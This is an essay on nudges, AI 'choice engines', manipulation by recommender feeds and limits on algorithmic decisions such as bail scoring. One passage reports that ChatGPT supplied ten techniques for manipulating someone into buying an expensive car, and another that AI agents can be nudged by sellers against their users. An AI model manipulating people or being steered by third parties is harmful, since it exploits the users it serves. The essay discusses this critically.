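The argument starts from the claim that people do not usually choose what is best for them. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study in which researchers showed each employee the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios: the employee's own, one based on colleagues' average choices and one based on their median choices. Although the employees had chosen their own portfolios with a good deal of money at stake, only 20 per cent preferred them to the median one.

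The next premise is that somebody has to present the options in some way. Suppose the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She can choose the order she thinks is best for her customers, choose one at random, or try to make everyone as fat as possible. Hardly anyone would recommend the last two. Defaults, which determine what happens to people who do nothing, raise the same problem. When employees had to fill in a form to join a company savings plan, 49 per cent joined at first, compared with 86 per cent when they were enrolled automatically and could opt out. Making everyone choose isn't neutral either, because it produces an enrolment rate between those two and forces a decision on people who would rather not make one.

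Thaler and Sunstein conclude that if planners can't avoid influencing people, they should steer people towards what is good for them and leave every option open. They call this libertarian paternalism. They later used "nudge" for any change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without forbidding anything or making it much more expensive. The same reasoning applies to recommender systems, because a feed has to put some post first.

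The second premise shows that the director will affect what people eat, but not that she must act on her own view of a good diet, since she could rank the dishes by popularity instead. Thaler and Sunstein consider similar methods for planners who can't measure welfare directly, such as adopting whatever most people would choose if asked, or the rule that the fewest people opt out of. They admit that the first method can be circular, since what people choose may depend on the default. The second has a similar weakness. Defaults work partly because people put off changing them, and this also keeps people in plans that don't suit them.

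Some nudges go beyond what is unavoidable. In a scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, those who joined increased their savings from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of their pay after three raises. Because they had chosen to join, the scheme is easier to defend than a default they might never have noticed.

### Choice engines

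Most nudges treat everyone alike, so they can fail to help the people they are meant for. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A label could therefore improve the average diet and still leave people worse off overall.

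In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) proposes AI "choice engines" to help people decide better. In a 2024 draft, he describes them as tools that ask people about themselves and recommend options. An employer's engine might enrol each worker in the pension plan most likely to suit someone of that age, income and family, and let them opt out. An engine for car buyers might rank models as good, better and best, taking into account fuel costs that the buyer would otherwise neglect.

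The evidence that buyers neglect fuel costs is mixed. One study that Sunstein cites estimated that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Other studies found that buyers respond to petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel economy doesn't change which cars they buy. Some buyers may care more about other things, in which case the choice engine would be overriding a preference rather than correcting a mistake.

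Choice engines could also differ in how strongly they steer people. A mild one offers a menu, a firmer one adds extra clicks and an "are you sure?" prompt, and a highly paternalistic one blocks options rated as bad. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom, but only as a presumption that a large enough harm can override. He would also let engines account for harm to others, for example by pricing carbon emissions at $100 a ton. That needs a separate justification, because the steering is no longer for the buyer's own good.

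Sunstein sees several ways for choice engines to go wrong. They might rely on crude cues such as age and income, or their owners might use them to exploit people's biases. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it supplied ten techniques, the first of which was to show them even more expensive cars. Engines may also have their own biases. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* compares language models with people on tasks such as whether they accept a default or a suggested basket of goods. If sellers can nudge the engine, a shopper who relies on it may end up with whatever the seller put forward. Sunstein calls for legal safeguards, and in *Liberal AI* (2026) he argues that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity.

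### Adapted and idealised preferences

The argument so far concerns people who have sensible goals but fail to reach them. Two older philosophical arguments cast doubt on the goals themselves.

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to argue against the idea that a society does well by satisfying whatever preferences its members have. On that view, keeping grapes out of reach does no harm to a fox that has stopped wanting them. Elster distinguished the fox's change, which it never decided to make, from deliberately learning to want what one can have, as an injured runner might learn to enjoy swimming.

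In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their situation, because they knew no other. A policy that gave them only what they asked for would have given them very little.

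Software that learns from people's behaviour can reinforce choices they made only because they knew of few alternatives. Suppose a woman opens only advertisements for cleaning jobs because nobody she knows has done any other work. A job site that learns from her clicks will show her more cleaning jobs, and her next clicks will seem to confirm that she prefers them. If the site also showed her apprenticeships, it would be steering her, but few people would object.

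This example supports widening someone's options more than pushing her towards one of them. Nussbaum's own remedy is to guarantee everyone certain basic capabilities, such as health and education, and leave them free to decide how to use those capabilities. It is also easy to misjudge other people's preferences. The woman may have thought about an apprenticeship and decided that she needs the money now, and her clicks would look the same as if she had never considered one.

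If people's actual wants are an unreliable standard, what they would want under better conditions may be a good one. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. The philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) with the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids. The question has to be about the real Lonnie because the informed one has different needs. The informed Lonnie wouldn't need a guidebook, for example, but he would want the real Lonnie to have one.

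Thaler and Sunstein use nearly the same standard. They count a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. This standard works well for Lonnie, who wants to feel better but is wrong about how. It is harder to apply to decisions about a career or health insurance, where nobody can observe what a perfectly informed person would choose.

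In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Robert Sugden (2016) argues that economists who judge choices by what people would choose without psychological errors are imagining a rational agent inside each human being, with stable preferences that the errors prevent it from acting on. He doubts that this agent exists. A cafeteria customer who makes no errors may still take whichever dish comes first. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* also rejects this standard, on the ground that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and proposes a different way to tell when someone is choosing badly.

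A choice engine used by millions of people would have to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, as Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* points out in reply to *Liberal AI*. It might treat a nightly dessert as a lapse of self-control when the person simply loves dessert. People who follow its advice for years may also come to want what it recommends. Its predictions would then be accurate even if it had misjudged their preferences at the start.

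### The standard "better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) offers a test that seems to avoid these difficulties, which is that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains the test with invented cases. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Ted wants to give up smoking, and the horrible pictures on cigarette packets help him do it. Both men wanted the result before the nudge and still want it afterwards.

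In a harder case, Mary has a Bronze health plan by default, which is cheap but limited, and she prefers it to the alternatives. In a parallel world her default is the expensive Gold plan, and there she prefers Gold. Her approval can't show which default was better for her, because she would approve of either. Sunstein accepts this and says that somebody then has to make a judgement about Mary's welfare, perhaps after looking at what informed people pick when they choose for themselves. The test can still rule out a plan that Mary would end up disliking, but an app that got someone playing poker every night would pass if she came to love the game. Sunstein recognises this danger and recalls the end of *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

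Sugden objects that *Nudge* switches between two meanings of the test. Sometimes people's judgement means what they would think if they made no errors. This covers a great many nudges, but it lets the planner decide what counts as an error. At other times it means that people admit they are failing to do what they want, which respects their judgement but applies much less often. Sugden imagines a customer called Jane, who is overweight and keeps choosing cream cake although she knows what dieticians advise. She might say that she can't resist it, but she might also say that she doesn't want to live to a great age, that her thin grandparents died young anyway, or that the advice will probably change. Some of these reasons are poor, but Jane doesn't admit to choosing wrongly in any of them. Sugden suspects that such answers would be more common than admissions of weak will.

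Sunstein replies that the test is meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to refute the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept in a mild form. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which finds a better route than the driver would, but to a destination the driver has chosen. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had some problem with self-control.

In a 2018 rejoinder, Sugden notes that the survey set a low bar and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather see how many people accept help when it is offered. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. They used it about 3,000 times a week, or once for every 900 users. Over a year, that could amount to nearly 6 per cent of users if nobody used the button twice.

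Sugden's more important point concerns Thomas, another of Sunstein's characters, who agrees to an operation because his doctor stressed what he would lose without it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content with the decision. But just before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on how someone presents the facts, the doctor can't use it to decide how to present them.

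Sugden seems right about this. Later approval is better evidence when the person wanted the result beforehand and still wants it when the options are presented differently. Luke's reminders would probably pass that stricter test, but neither of Mary's defaults would, because each plan appeals to her only when it is the default.

### Nudges that watch and adjust

In *Hypernudge*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) also uses satellite navigation as an example, but to show how digital nudges differ from fixed ones such as a cafeteria layout or a speed hump. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps follows each car and uses live traffic data to revise its suggestions when the driver ignores them. It also sends data to the company, which can combine it with everyone else's and use it for other purposes. Yeung calls this a hypernudge. A single change by Facebook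 can affect millions of people at once, and they can't inspect the software that produced it.

Personalised steering is much harder to notice than a cafeteria's, although each suggestion from the map is still an ordinary nudge and the difference could be called a matter of degree. Cafeteria customers all see the same counter and can complain to each other if the cake has moved to the back, while people with personalised feeds have no common layout to compare. The satnav defence also depends on the driver choosing the destination, so it doesn't cover a feed whose owner has decided that users should spend more time on it.

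Yeung considers whether consent could solve the problem. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food more prominently to help people choose it, though the sign might weaken the effect. A platform could put a similar notice in its terms, but few people would read it. By one estimate, reading the privacy policies of the services a person uses would take 244 hours a year.

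This objection largely doesn't apply to labels, warnings and reminders, because they influence people openly. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein says that they strengthen people's capacity to choose for themselves. However, he also says that calorie labels are among the nudges that do least for people with poor self-control. The nudges that most respect people's judgement may therefore do little for those in greatest need of help.

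### How well nudges work

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of many published experiments. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person in the nudged group would do better than about 67 per cent of the comparison group. If nudging had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

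Mertens and colleagues also found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) corrected for this and concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that they estimated an effect size of 0.04, and another team estimated 0.01. At 0.04, the average nudged person would do better than about 52 per cent of the comparison group.

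Data Colada argued that averages of such different studies are meaningless, whether or not anyone corrects them. Maier and colleagues accepted in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that variation between studies matters. An average effect near zero could hide a few nudges that work well among many that do nothing. Automatic enrolment in savings plans may well be one of the few that work.

Another way to deal with publication bias is to include unpublished trials. DellaVigna and Linos, in *RCTs to scale*, obtained every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. If 175 people in a thousand would have responded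 to an ordinary letter, the average government nudge would add about 14 more. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap between the two samples to selective publication. The 1.4-point figure is probably the better guide to what a planner can expect.

Personalisation might improve on that. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, a trial in which a team mostly from Google divided 13,463 Fitbit users into four groups. One group received no nudges from the study. The other three got one message a day encouraging them to walk more, all from the same library. For one of these groups, the software picked the message and time at random. For another, it followed the person's answers to an initial survey. For the last, an algorithm learned from data such as recent steps and reactions to earlier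 messages.

After one month, people nudged by the learning algorithm were walking 296 more steps a day than those with no nudges, and over 200 more than those sent random or survey-based messages. After two months, the main test, they were still 210 steps a day ahead of the group without nudges, or roughly two minutes' walking, but their lead over the other two groups was no longer statistically significant. Lee and colleagues write that the adaptive approach outperformed fixed rules, but the trial clearly supports this only for the first month. The main analysis included only 7,711 of the people enrolled, 86 per cent of them women.

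Other recent results differ. *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* describes a national programme in Singapore that sent AI-personalised nudges to more than 84,000 people and helped raise their daily steps by 6.2 per cent over 12 weeks. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports experiments that found no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a single generic one, though political persuasion relies more on argument than on the layout of options. It is also unclear how long such effects last. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine*, a review of health nudges, found mixed results for messages, and several of the studies it covers reported limited evidence that people kept up their new habits.

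## The view that people should form their own preferences

A Fitbit user who walks 210 more steps a day because of an app's messages is probably a little healthier, and may be glad of the help. Some philosophers would still want to know how the app got her to do it. They think people should form their own preferences, and that an influence can wrong someone even when it does them good. In outline, the argument is this:

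1. A person's life is their own only if they can endorse the desires that direct it.
2. Hidden or exploitative influence prevents that endorsement.
3. Commercial ranking systems exert such influence.
4. So these systems wrong people, even people who end up satisfied.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people have a claim on others not to interfere with how they make up their minds. Most people would probably accept some form of this assumption, so the dispute is mainly about the numbered steps.

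### Frankfurt's account of the will

Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The latter is a second-order desire, a desire about another desire. People can have such desires without wanting to act on the desire in question. A novelist writing about gamblers, for example, might want to feel the pull of the roulette table without wanting to place a bet. The addict, by contrast, wants his desire to stay clean to be the one he acts on, and Frankfurt calls this more specific kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. If the addict gives in to the craving, his will is not the will he wants. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks people exercise free will when they bring their will into line with their second-order volitions.

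Frankfurt contrasts persons with "wantons", who have no second-order volitions. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that a wanton may feel conflicting urges but does not care which moves him. If a feed keeps a wanton up until two in the morning, it hasn't frustrated any wish he had about his own will. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is happy to be addicted. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt holds that this man acts freely when he takes the drug and is responsible for taking it. He still lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on.

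Second-order desires may not deserve this authority. Suppose a gay teenager from a strict religious family wants to be rid of his attraction to boys. That second-order desire probably came from his parents and his church, while the attraction seems more his own. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt, in later articles, paid more attention to which of these competing desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly. That may not help the teenager, who isn't wholehearted about either.

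A less demanding version of the idea doesn't rank one kind of desire above another. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) require only that people can, on reflection, roughly explain their reasons for an action and endorse them. People don't have to examine everything they do, and their reasons can include emotions and commitments. The first premise is more plausible in this form.

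### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues explain manipulation by comparing it with persuasion and coercion. A car dealership manager, for example, wants her staff to work late in summer. She might persuade them by pointing out that customers stay out later and commissions will rise, or by offering overtime pay. If that fails, she could coerce them by threatening to sack anyone who leaves early. The staff understand what is happening and comply because they have no acceptable alternative. If she doesn't actually have the power to sack anyone, she is deceiving them, which Susser and colleagues count as manipulation. They think people can also manipulate without lying, as when someone quietly mentions during an argument an unrelated matter that their partner feels guilty about.

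Susser and colleagues hold that an influence is manipulative only if its target is unaware of it or misunderstands how it works. Suppose a man loves martinis but ought not to drink. His friends don't want to be the only ones drinking, so they parade the finest martinis in front of him until he has one. According to Susser and colleagues, they haven't manipulated him, because he knew what they were doing and could weigh it like any other consideration. Now suppose other friends want him to stay sober and know he worries about his weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. On this view, these friends have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink, because he thinks the decision is his own and doesn't know about their plan.

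Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to define. A government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets doesn't usually explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. If the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking, that guess would be wrong, and the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

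Fewer practices count as manipulation under this account than one might expect, partly because it covers only intentional influence. Susser and colleagues' clearest case is the leaked Facebook document about young people who felt "anxious" or "useless". Timing advertisements to those moods would undoubtedly be manipulative, though Facebook denied doing so. They also object to Uber showing its drivers maps that mixed current and predicted demand for rides. But they accept messages telling a driver that she is $10 away from earning $330, because these exploit people's attachment to goals openly and without much targeting. The messages would become manipulative if Uber secretly timed them to a driver's unpaid bills.

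### Manipulation in plain sight

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, deny that manipulation has to be hidden. They count it as manipulation when someone changes a person's behaviour by undermining that person's ability to choose in line with their own goals, for example by preying on their emotions, passing whims or cognitive biases. Many of these weaknesses affect people just as much when they know about them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also hold that manipulation need not be hidden.

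The disagreement matters in a case where an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse in order to beat him to a promotion. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation. If the colleague can't resist, the employee has coerced him, and if he can resist but doesn't, he has acted for a bad reason. This seems to leave out the most likely possibility, that the colleague could have resisted but the employee made it much harder by targeting his weakest point. Benn and Lazar's account handles this possibility better, but it also implies that manipulation is very common, since plenty of ordinary advertising openly exploits people's weaknesses.

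Open and hidden influence also interfere with endorsement in different ways. The alcoholic knows what moved him and wishes it hadn't. The man who avoided the martinis approves of his decision, but if he found out what his friends had done, he might feel differently, or he might laugh and stay sober. The second premise is therefore too strong. Such influence often prevents people from endorsing their desires, but some people would endorse them anyway.

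### How much of this feeds do

Benn and Lazar distinguish between two things online advertisers do: tailoring the message and matching products with likely buyers. A lender that tailors its message might describe the same loan as prudent to one person and exciting to another, based on what it has inferred about each. This probably works better if neither knows about the other version, which gives some reason to call it manipulative. But most online advertising only matches products with likely buyers, much as a fishing magazine does for companies that make rods.

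*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* uses evidence about advertising, and about how people control their attention, to reject the common argument that users have little or no control over automated influences. It concludes that behavioural advertising is not much more effective than other kinds, and that people become harder to sway as the stakes rise. The third premise therefore holds for particular practices, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that feeds control people.

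Brown raises a different objection, which applies even when nobody is manipulating the user. A man who stops at a video for twelve seconds may be enjoying it or hating it, or he may have been interrupted. The feed registers the same twelve seconds in each case and will probably show him more videos like it. Brown argues that such a system frustrates second-order desires by design because it can't detect them. Experiments in which people chose to limit their own screen time suggest that what people want often conflicts with what they want to want. Still, a feed that ignores second-order desires won't always frustrate them, since someone who enjoys cookery videos may also be happy to enjoy them.

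### What a feed can tell its user

Brown also thinks feeds can help people be themselves. He argues that authenticity has at least two parts: acting on desires one endorses, and understanding oneself well enough to know which desires those are. Other people often help with this self-understanding. A mother might ask her brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. Brown suggests that a feed can sometimes prompt the same kind of reflection.

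Brown's invented example is Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife, Jing, since his early twenties. Jing knows that he is attracted to men, but it has never played much part in his life. Then he notices that much of his feed seems aimed at LGBTQ+ people. He concludes that he must behave like one of them online, and begins to want to present himself that way and explore his bisexuality. Brown also cites a similar real case, the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* cautions that not everyone who enjoys such films or music is gay or bisexual.

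The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks something is wrong with asking software what is in one's own mind. Doyle's *Listening to algorithms* (2024) compares the practice with the use of predictive algorithms in criminal law. A court that relies on them may treat a defendant as dangerous because people like him have reoffended, and he can feel entitled to be an exception. Doyle also gives the example of Amazon's Halo wristband, which estimated its wearers' emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for someone to rely on the wristband's estimate when announcing that he is angry. Doyle argues that what people believe, want and intend is up to them and not merely something they observe, so someone who settles the question with statistics about similar people gives up the job of making up their own mind.

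Brown replies that Hao still forms his own preferences. The feed raises questions for him, such as whether to explore his bisexuality, but he has to answer them himself. Doyle's argument, as Doyle accepts, applies only to people who take an algorithm's verdict at face value instead of weighing it with their other evidence. Brown adds that learning from people like oneself can be sensible. Someone deciding whether to have a child might reasonably ask how people with similar lives and personalities have found parenthood.

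This seems a good answer about Hao's decision, but a weaker one about his reasoning. He accepts without question that the feed shows him LGBTQ+ posts because of how he behaves. Brown points out that it might instead show them because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. That mistake would probably matter little to Hao, since he already knew he was bisexual.

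Brown's other example, Farah, has more to lose. She grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. When her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, she decides that she must still be behaving like one, so she spends more time with progressive friends and limits contact with her relatives. But she may be seeing those posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. In that case, she is distancing herself from her family to overcome a trait she may not have. Siavosh Sahebi and Paul Formosa, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Agency*, argue that people may lack autonomy if their practical identity results from false beliefs. Farah might be an example, although nobody has tried to manipulate her.

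Brown therefore wants users to be told why a recommender showed them a post. Farah needs to know whether a post was chosen because of her behaviour or her postcode, and how much each counted. Reading only that "users like you" enjoyed it wouldn't help her. Engineers still find it hard to give such explanations for the most complex models.

Giving users more control over their feeds has a drawback here too, because House would probably never have asked for sapphic music. Brown suggests that a system could show people what it has detected and let them choose whether to get more of it.

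### Parents, friends and advertisers

An obvious objection to this argument is that nobody's preferences are entirely their own. Parents choose their children's first language and often their religion, and friends pass on their taste in music. Susser and colleagues accept this. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say that people are only part-authors of their lives, and that autonomy means governing oneself despite outside influence. They also consider girls who hear that women are better suited to careers outside technology or medicine, a message that could easily affect a life more than any advertisement. They answer that online manipulators use information about a particular person to exploit their weaknesses, and that it is easy to find out who benefits.

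People also tailor how they influence one another, so personalisation alone does not set algorithms apart. A mother usually knows her son's weak points better than TikTok does, and a tactful friend waits for the right moment to raise a difficult subject. Most people welcome such attention from someone who cares about them. It is more unusual for a company to have such knowledge about millions of strangers. By comparing them with one another, it may also find weaknesses they haven't noticed in themselves.

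Conflicting interests aren't new either. Brown's lawyer chose her career to please her parents, and billboards are there to sell something. But people know what a billboard is for and can allow for the advertiser's motives. A feed looks more like a service, although its owner makes money by holding users' attention. When the company also knows a lot about each user, its conflict of interest is a stronger reason for suspicion than the advertiser's.

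Opacity only partly distinguishes algorithms from other influences on people's preferences. Children can't see their parents' motives, but they can ask about them later or compare experiences with a sibling. A feed's users can do little of either, and even its engineers may be unable to explain a particular recommendation. Susser and colleagues compare digital technology to a pair of glasses, which people look through and notice only when something goes wrong. But the influence of social class or fashion can be just as hard to trace.

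The largest difference is scale. Suppose a campaign's targeted messages persuade one in 200 of ten million voters to switch sides. Each voter is very unlikely to switch, but 50,000 do, which moves the gap between the candidates by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. They think each voter has only a weak complaint, partly because an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect than one that is sure to succeed. They are more worried that a few people can acquire this much power over everyone else. Newspaper owners have had similar power, but they couldn't tailor the front page to each reader.

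Benn and Lazar add that targeted influence can do harm even when it doesn't work. People tend to think that it works on others but not on themselves. If a voter believes that software controls her opponents' opinions, she has little reason to argue with them in good faith. Only the companies know how well their methods work. Feeds also help human manipulators find an audience, because lies and provocation hold people's attention.

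### Whether disclosure cures the wrong

If an influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, explaining it honestly should end the manipulation, but it can also make the influence stronger. Benn and Lazar suggest that people would be less likely to click on an advertisement if they knew it had appeared because their mouse had twice hovered over a picture. They also cite research in which personalised advertising by trusted brands worked better when the brands were open about it, though openness from brands that people did not trust made them more resistant. If a betting app tells a man that it sends him offers when he seems lonely, he knows why he gets them, but he is still lonely when they arrive.

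Ashton and Franklin would go further and have a recommender ask permission before showing someone anything likely to change their preferences. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content before they watch. The system would first have to know the likely effect of each recommendation, which would be difficult. Ashton and Franklin also see a way around their own proposal, since a system could first influence what people want to want and then get their sincere permission to change their other preferences.

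Disclosure and permission do little to limit companies' power. Benn and Lazar argue that individual users' consent can't make that power legitimate, since it grew out of millions of uncoordinated choices. They think the remedy has to be collective, but they would be even more reluctant to give governments the same access to people's digital lives, and they admit that they have no good solution.

### People who end up satisfied

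The argument's conclusion applies even to people who are happy with the result, which is its most contentious part. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) describes the harm to autonomy as deeper than any economic loss. Their longer article quotes Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own flat even though a decorator might do it better. Plenty of people would gladly hire the decorator, but that is also a choice, and Scanlon's example gives them a reason to object only if the decorator acts without their permission.

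Frankfurt's example of the willing addict, who is glad to be addicted, offers another explanation of what a satisfied user might lack. Suppose a woman loves chess because her feed kept showing her chess videos, and she is glad that she loves it. Her desires agree with each other, but the feed may have caused them to agree. Frankfurt says that people can feel a lack of freedom when such agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". If this is an objection to the feed, it also applies to a father who taught his daughter chess when she was five.

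What she would think if she knew why the feed showed her chess videos seems to matter more. If it showed them because people who liked her other videos also liked chess, she probably wouldn't mind. If it had learned to send them after arguments with her boyfriend, when she was least able to put the phone down, she might feel manipulated. Her reaction can't fully settle the matter, since a system that changed what she wants might also have changed how she feels about being changed.

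Benn and Lazar object to manipulation for a reason that doesn't depend on how people react to it. They argue that manipulators treat others as subordinates whose will they may override, which is disrespectful whatever the victims later think of the result. This objection seems right about companies that deliberately exploit people's weaknesses, even if some of their users are delighted. It is much less convincing about a feed that changes someone's tastes as a side effect of guessing what she will enjoy. Even deliberate manipulation isn't always wrong on balance. Susser and colleagues accept that it might be justified to save a kidnapping victim, though they would still count the harm to the kidnapper's autonomy against it.

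## The case for restraint in decisions about people

Software now helps decide who goes free before trial, who gets a loan, a job interview or welfare benefits, and which families child-protection workers visit. Unlike a user who can close an app when she feels manipulated by her feed, a defendant held for a bail hearing can't opt out of the court's decision, and what he wants may have little bearing on it. People who want restraint in these decisions mostly worry about who makes them and on what grounds.

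*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses college admissions to illustrate three ways to use software in decisions about people. A college might program a computer to apply a rule its staff wrote, such as a minimum test score plus one extracurricular activity. It might train a model to imitate its admissions officers' past decisions. Or it might train a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the best predictions. Some arguments for restraint apply to all three methods, while others apply only to the last.

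### Tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous for ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed remarks into questions. He was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, including judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he accepts that computers can make such decisions and may sometimes get them right, but says they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

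In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats that he sees no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thinks its intelligence would be alien to some human affairs, because its knowledge comes from a different experience of the world. A judge who sentences a young father, for example, was once a child and may know what it is like to let a family down.

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", couldn't see what was wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He feared that a machine's patients would come to see themselves as objects, as he thought many surgeons already saw their patients. A defendant given a bail score might feel the same way. But the comparison with surgeons weakens Weizenbaum's argument, because it shows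 that people can dehumanise each other without a computer, and a defendant may fare no better in five minutes with a bored judge.

Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility is easier to act on. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) reports his 1972 argument that when no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it. An institution could partly fix this by naming an official who must explain and defend each decision, and some laws give people a right to human review. Neither measure would answer his main argument, that these tasks demand wisdom and nobody now knows how to make a computer wise. The word "now" allows for progress, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence of wisdom if correct decisions don't.

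### Choices that a score cannot settle

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) starts from the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices. Suppose a diner has tried the apple pie and the lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier than the other. If they were equally tasty, any small improvement to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But she may like the pie more with whipped cream and still not find it tastier than the sorbet. Chang concludes that the two desserts are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. The diner can still choose rationally by committing herself to one, which gives her a reason she didn't have before.

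Goodman argues that a machine-learning system can't resolve choices between options that are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The system needs a single score to optimise, and one score must be higher than another, lower or the same. Someone has to commit to a value before the system can run, and the finished score doesn't show that anyone did.

Goodman's main example is fairness, which has more than twenty definitions in the machine-learning literature. Two of them conflict in this invented case. A bail tool labels defendants from two groups as high or low risk. In each group, 60 per cent of those labelled high risk and 20 per cent of those labelled low risk would reoffend if released.

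| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50, of whom 30 would reoffend | 25, of whom 15 would reoffend |
| Labelled low risk | 50, of whom 10 would reoffend | 75, of whom 15 would reoffend |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Would not reoffend but labelled high risk | 20 (33%) | 10 (14%) |

People labeled high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in either group, which seems fair. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get that label, which seems unfair. An imperfect tool generally can't meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates.

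Not everyone accepts Chang's account. The philosopher John Broome, for instance, explains such cases by the vagueness of words like "better". Whichever account is right, somebody still has to choose a definition of fairness. Goodman accepts that a computer can then apply it, and he even thinks many decisions now made by people should go to AI. His argument therefore restricts machines much less than Weizenbaum's does, unless the hard choice comes up again in each case. For example, a judge may have to weigh a defendant's job and children against a modest risk to the public. A machine of the kind Benavoli and colleagues propose, which lets people leave two options unranked, could at least return such cases to people.

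An organisation may never make the choice deliberately. Wang and colleagues point out that when a government agency buys a decision tool, it also hands some of its policy-making to the developer, often without realising it.

### The record of similar people

A bail score is based on how often people with similar records have been arrested again or missed court. *Precision justice* describes the hope behind such tools that comparing a person with others "like" them will identify the intervention that suits that person. Critics reply that the comparison reveals little about a defendant's intentions or his efforts to change. If 35 in every 100 people with his score would be arrested again, a court that jails all 100 jails 65 who wouldn't be. Casey Doyle suggests that the defendant may well feel that he is entitled to be an exception.

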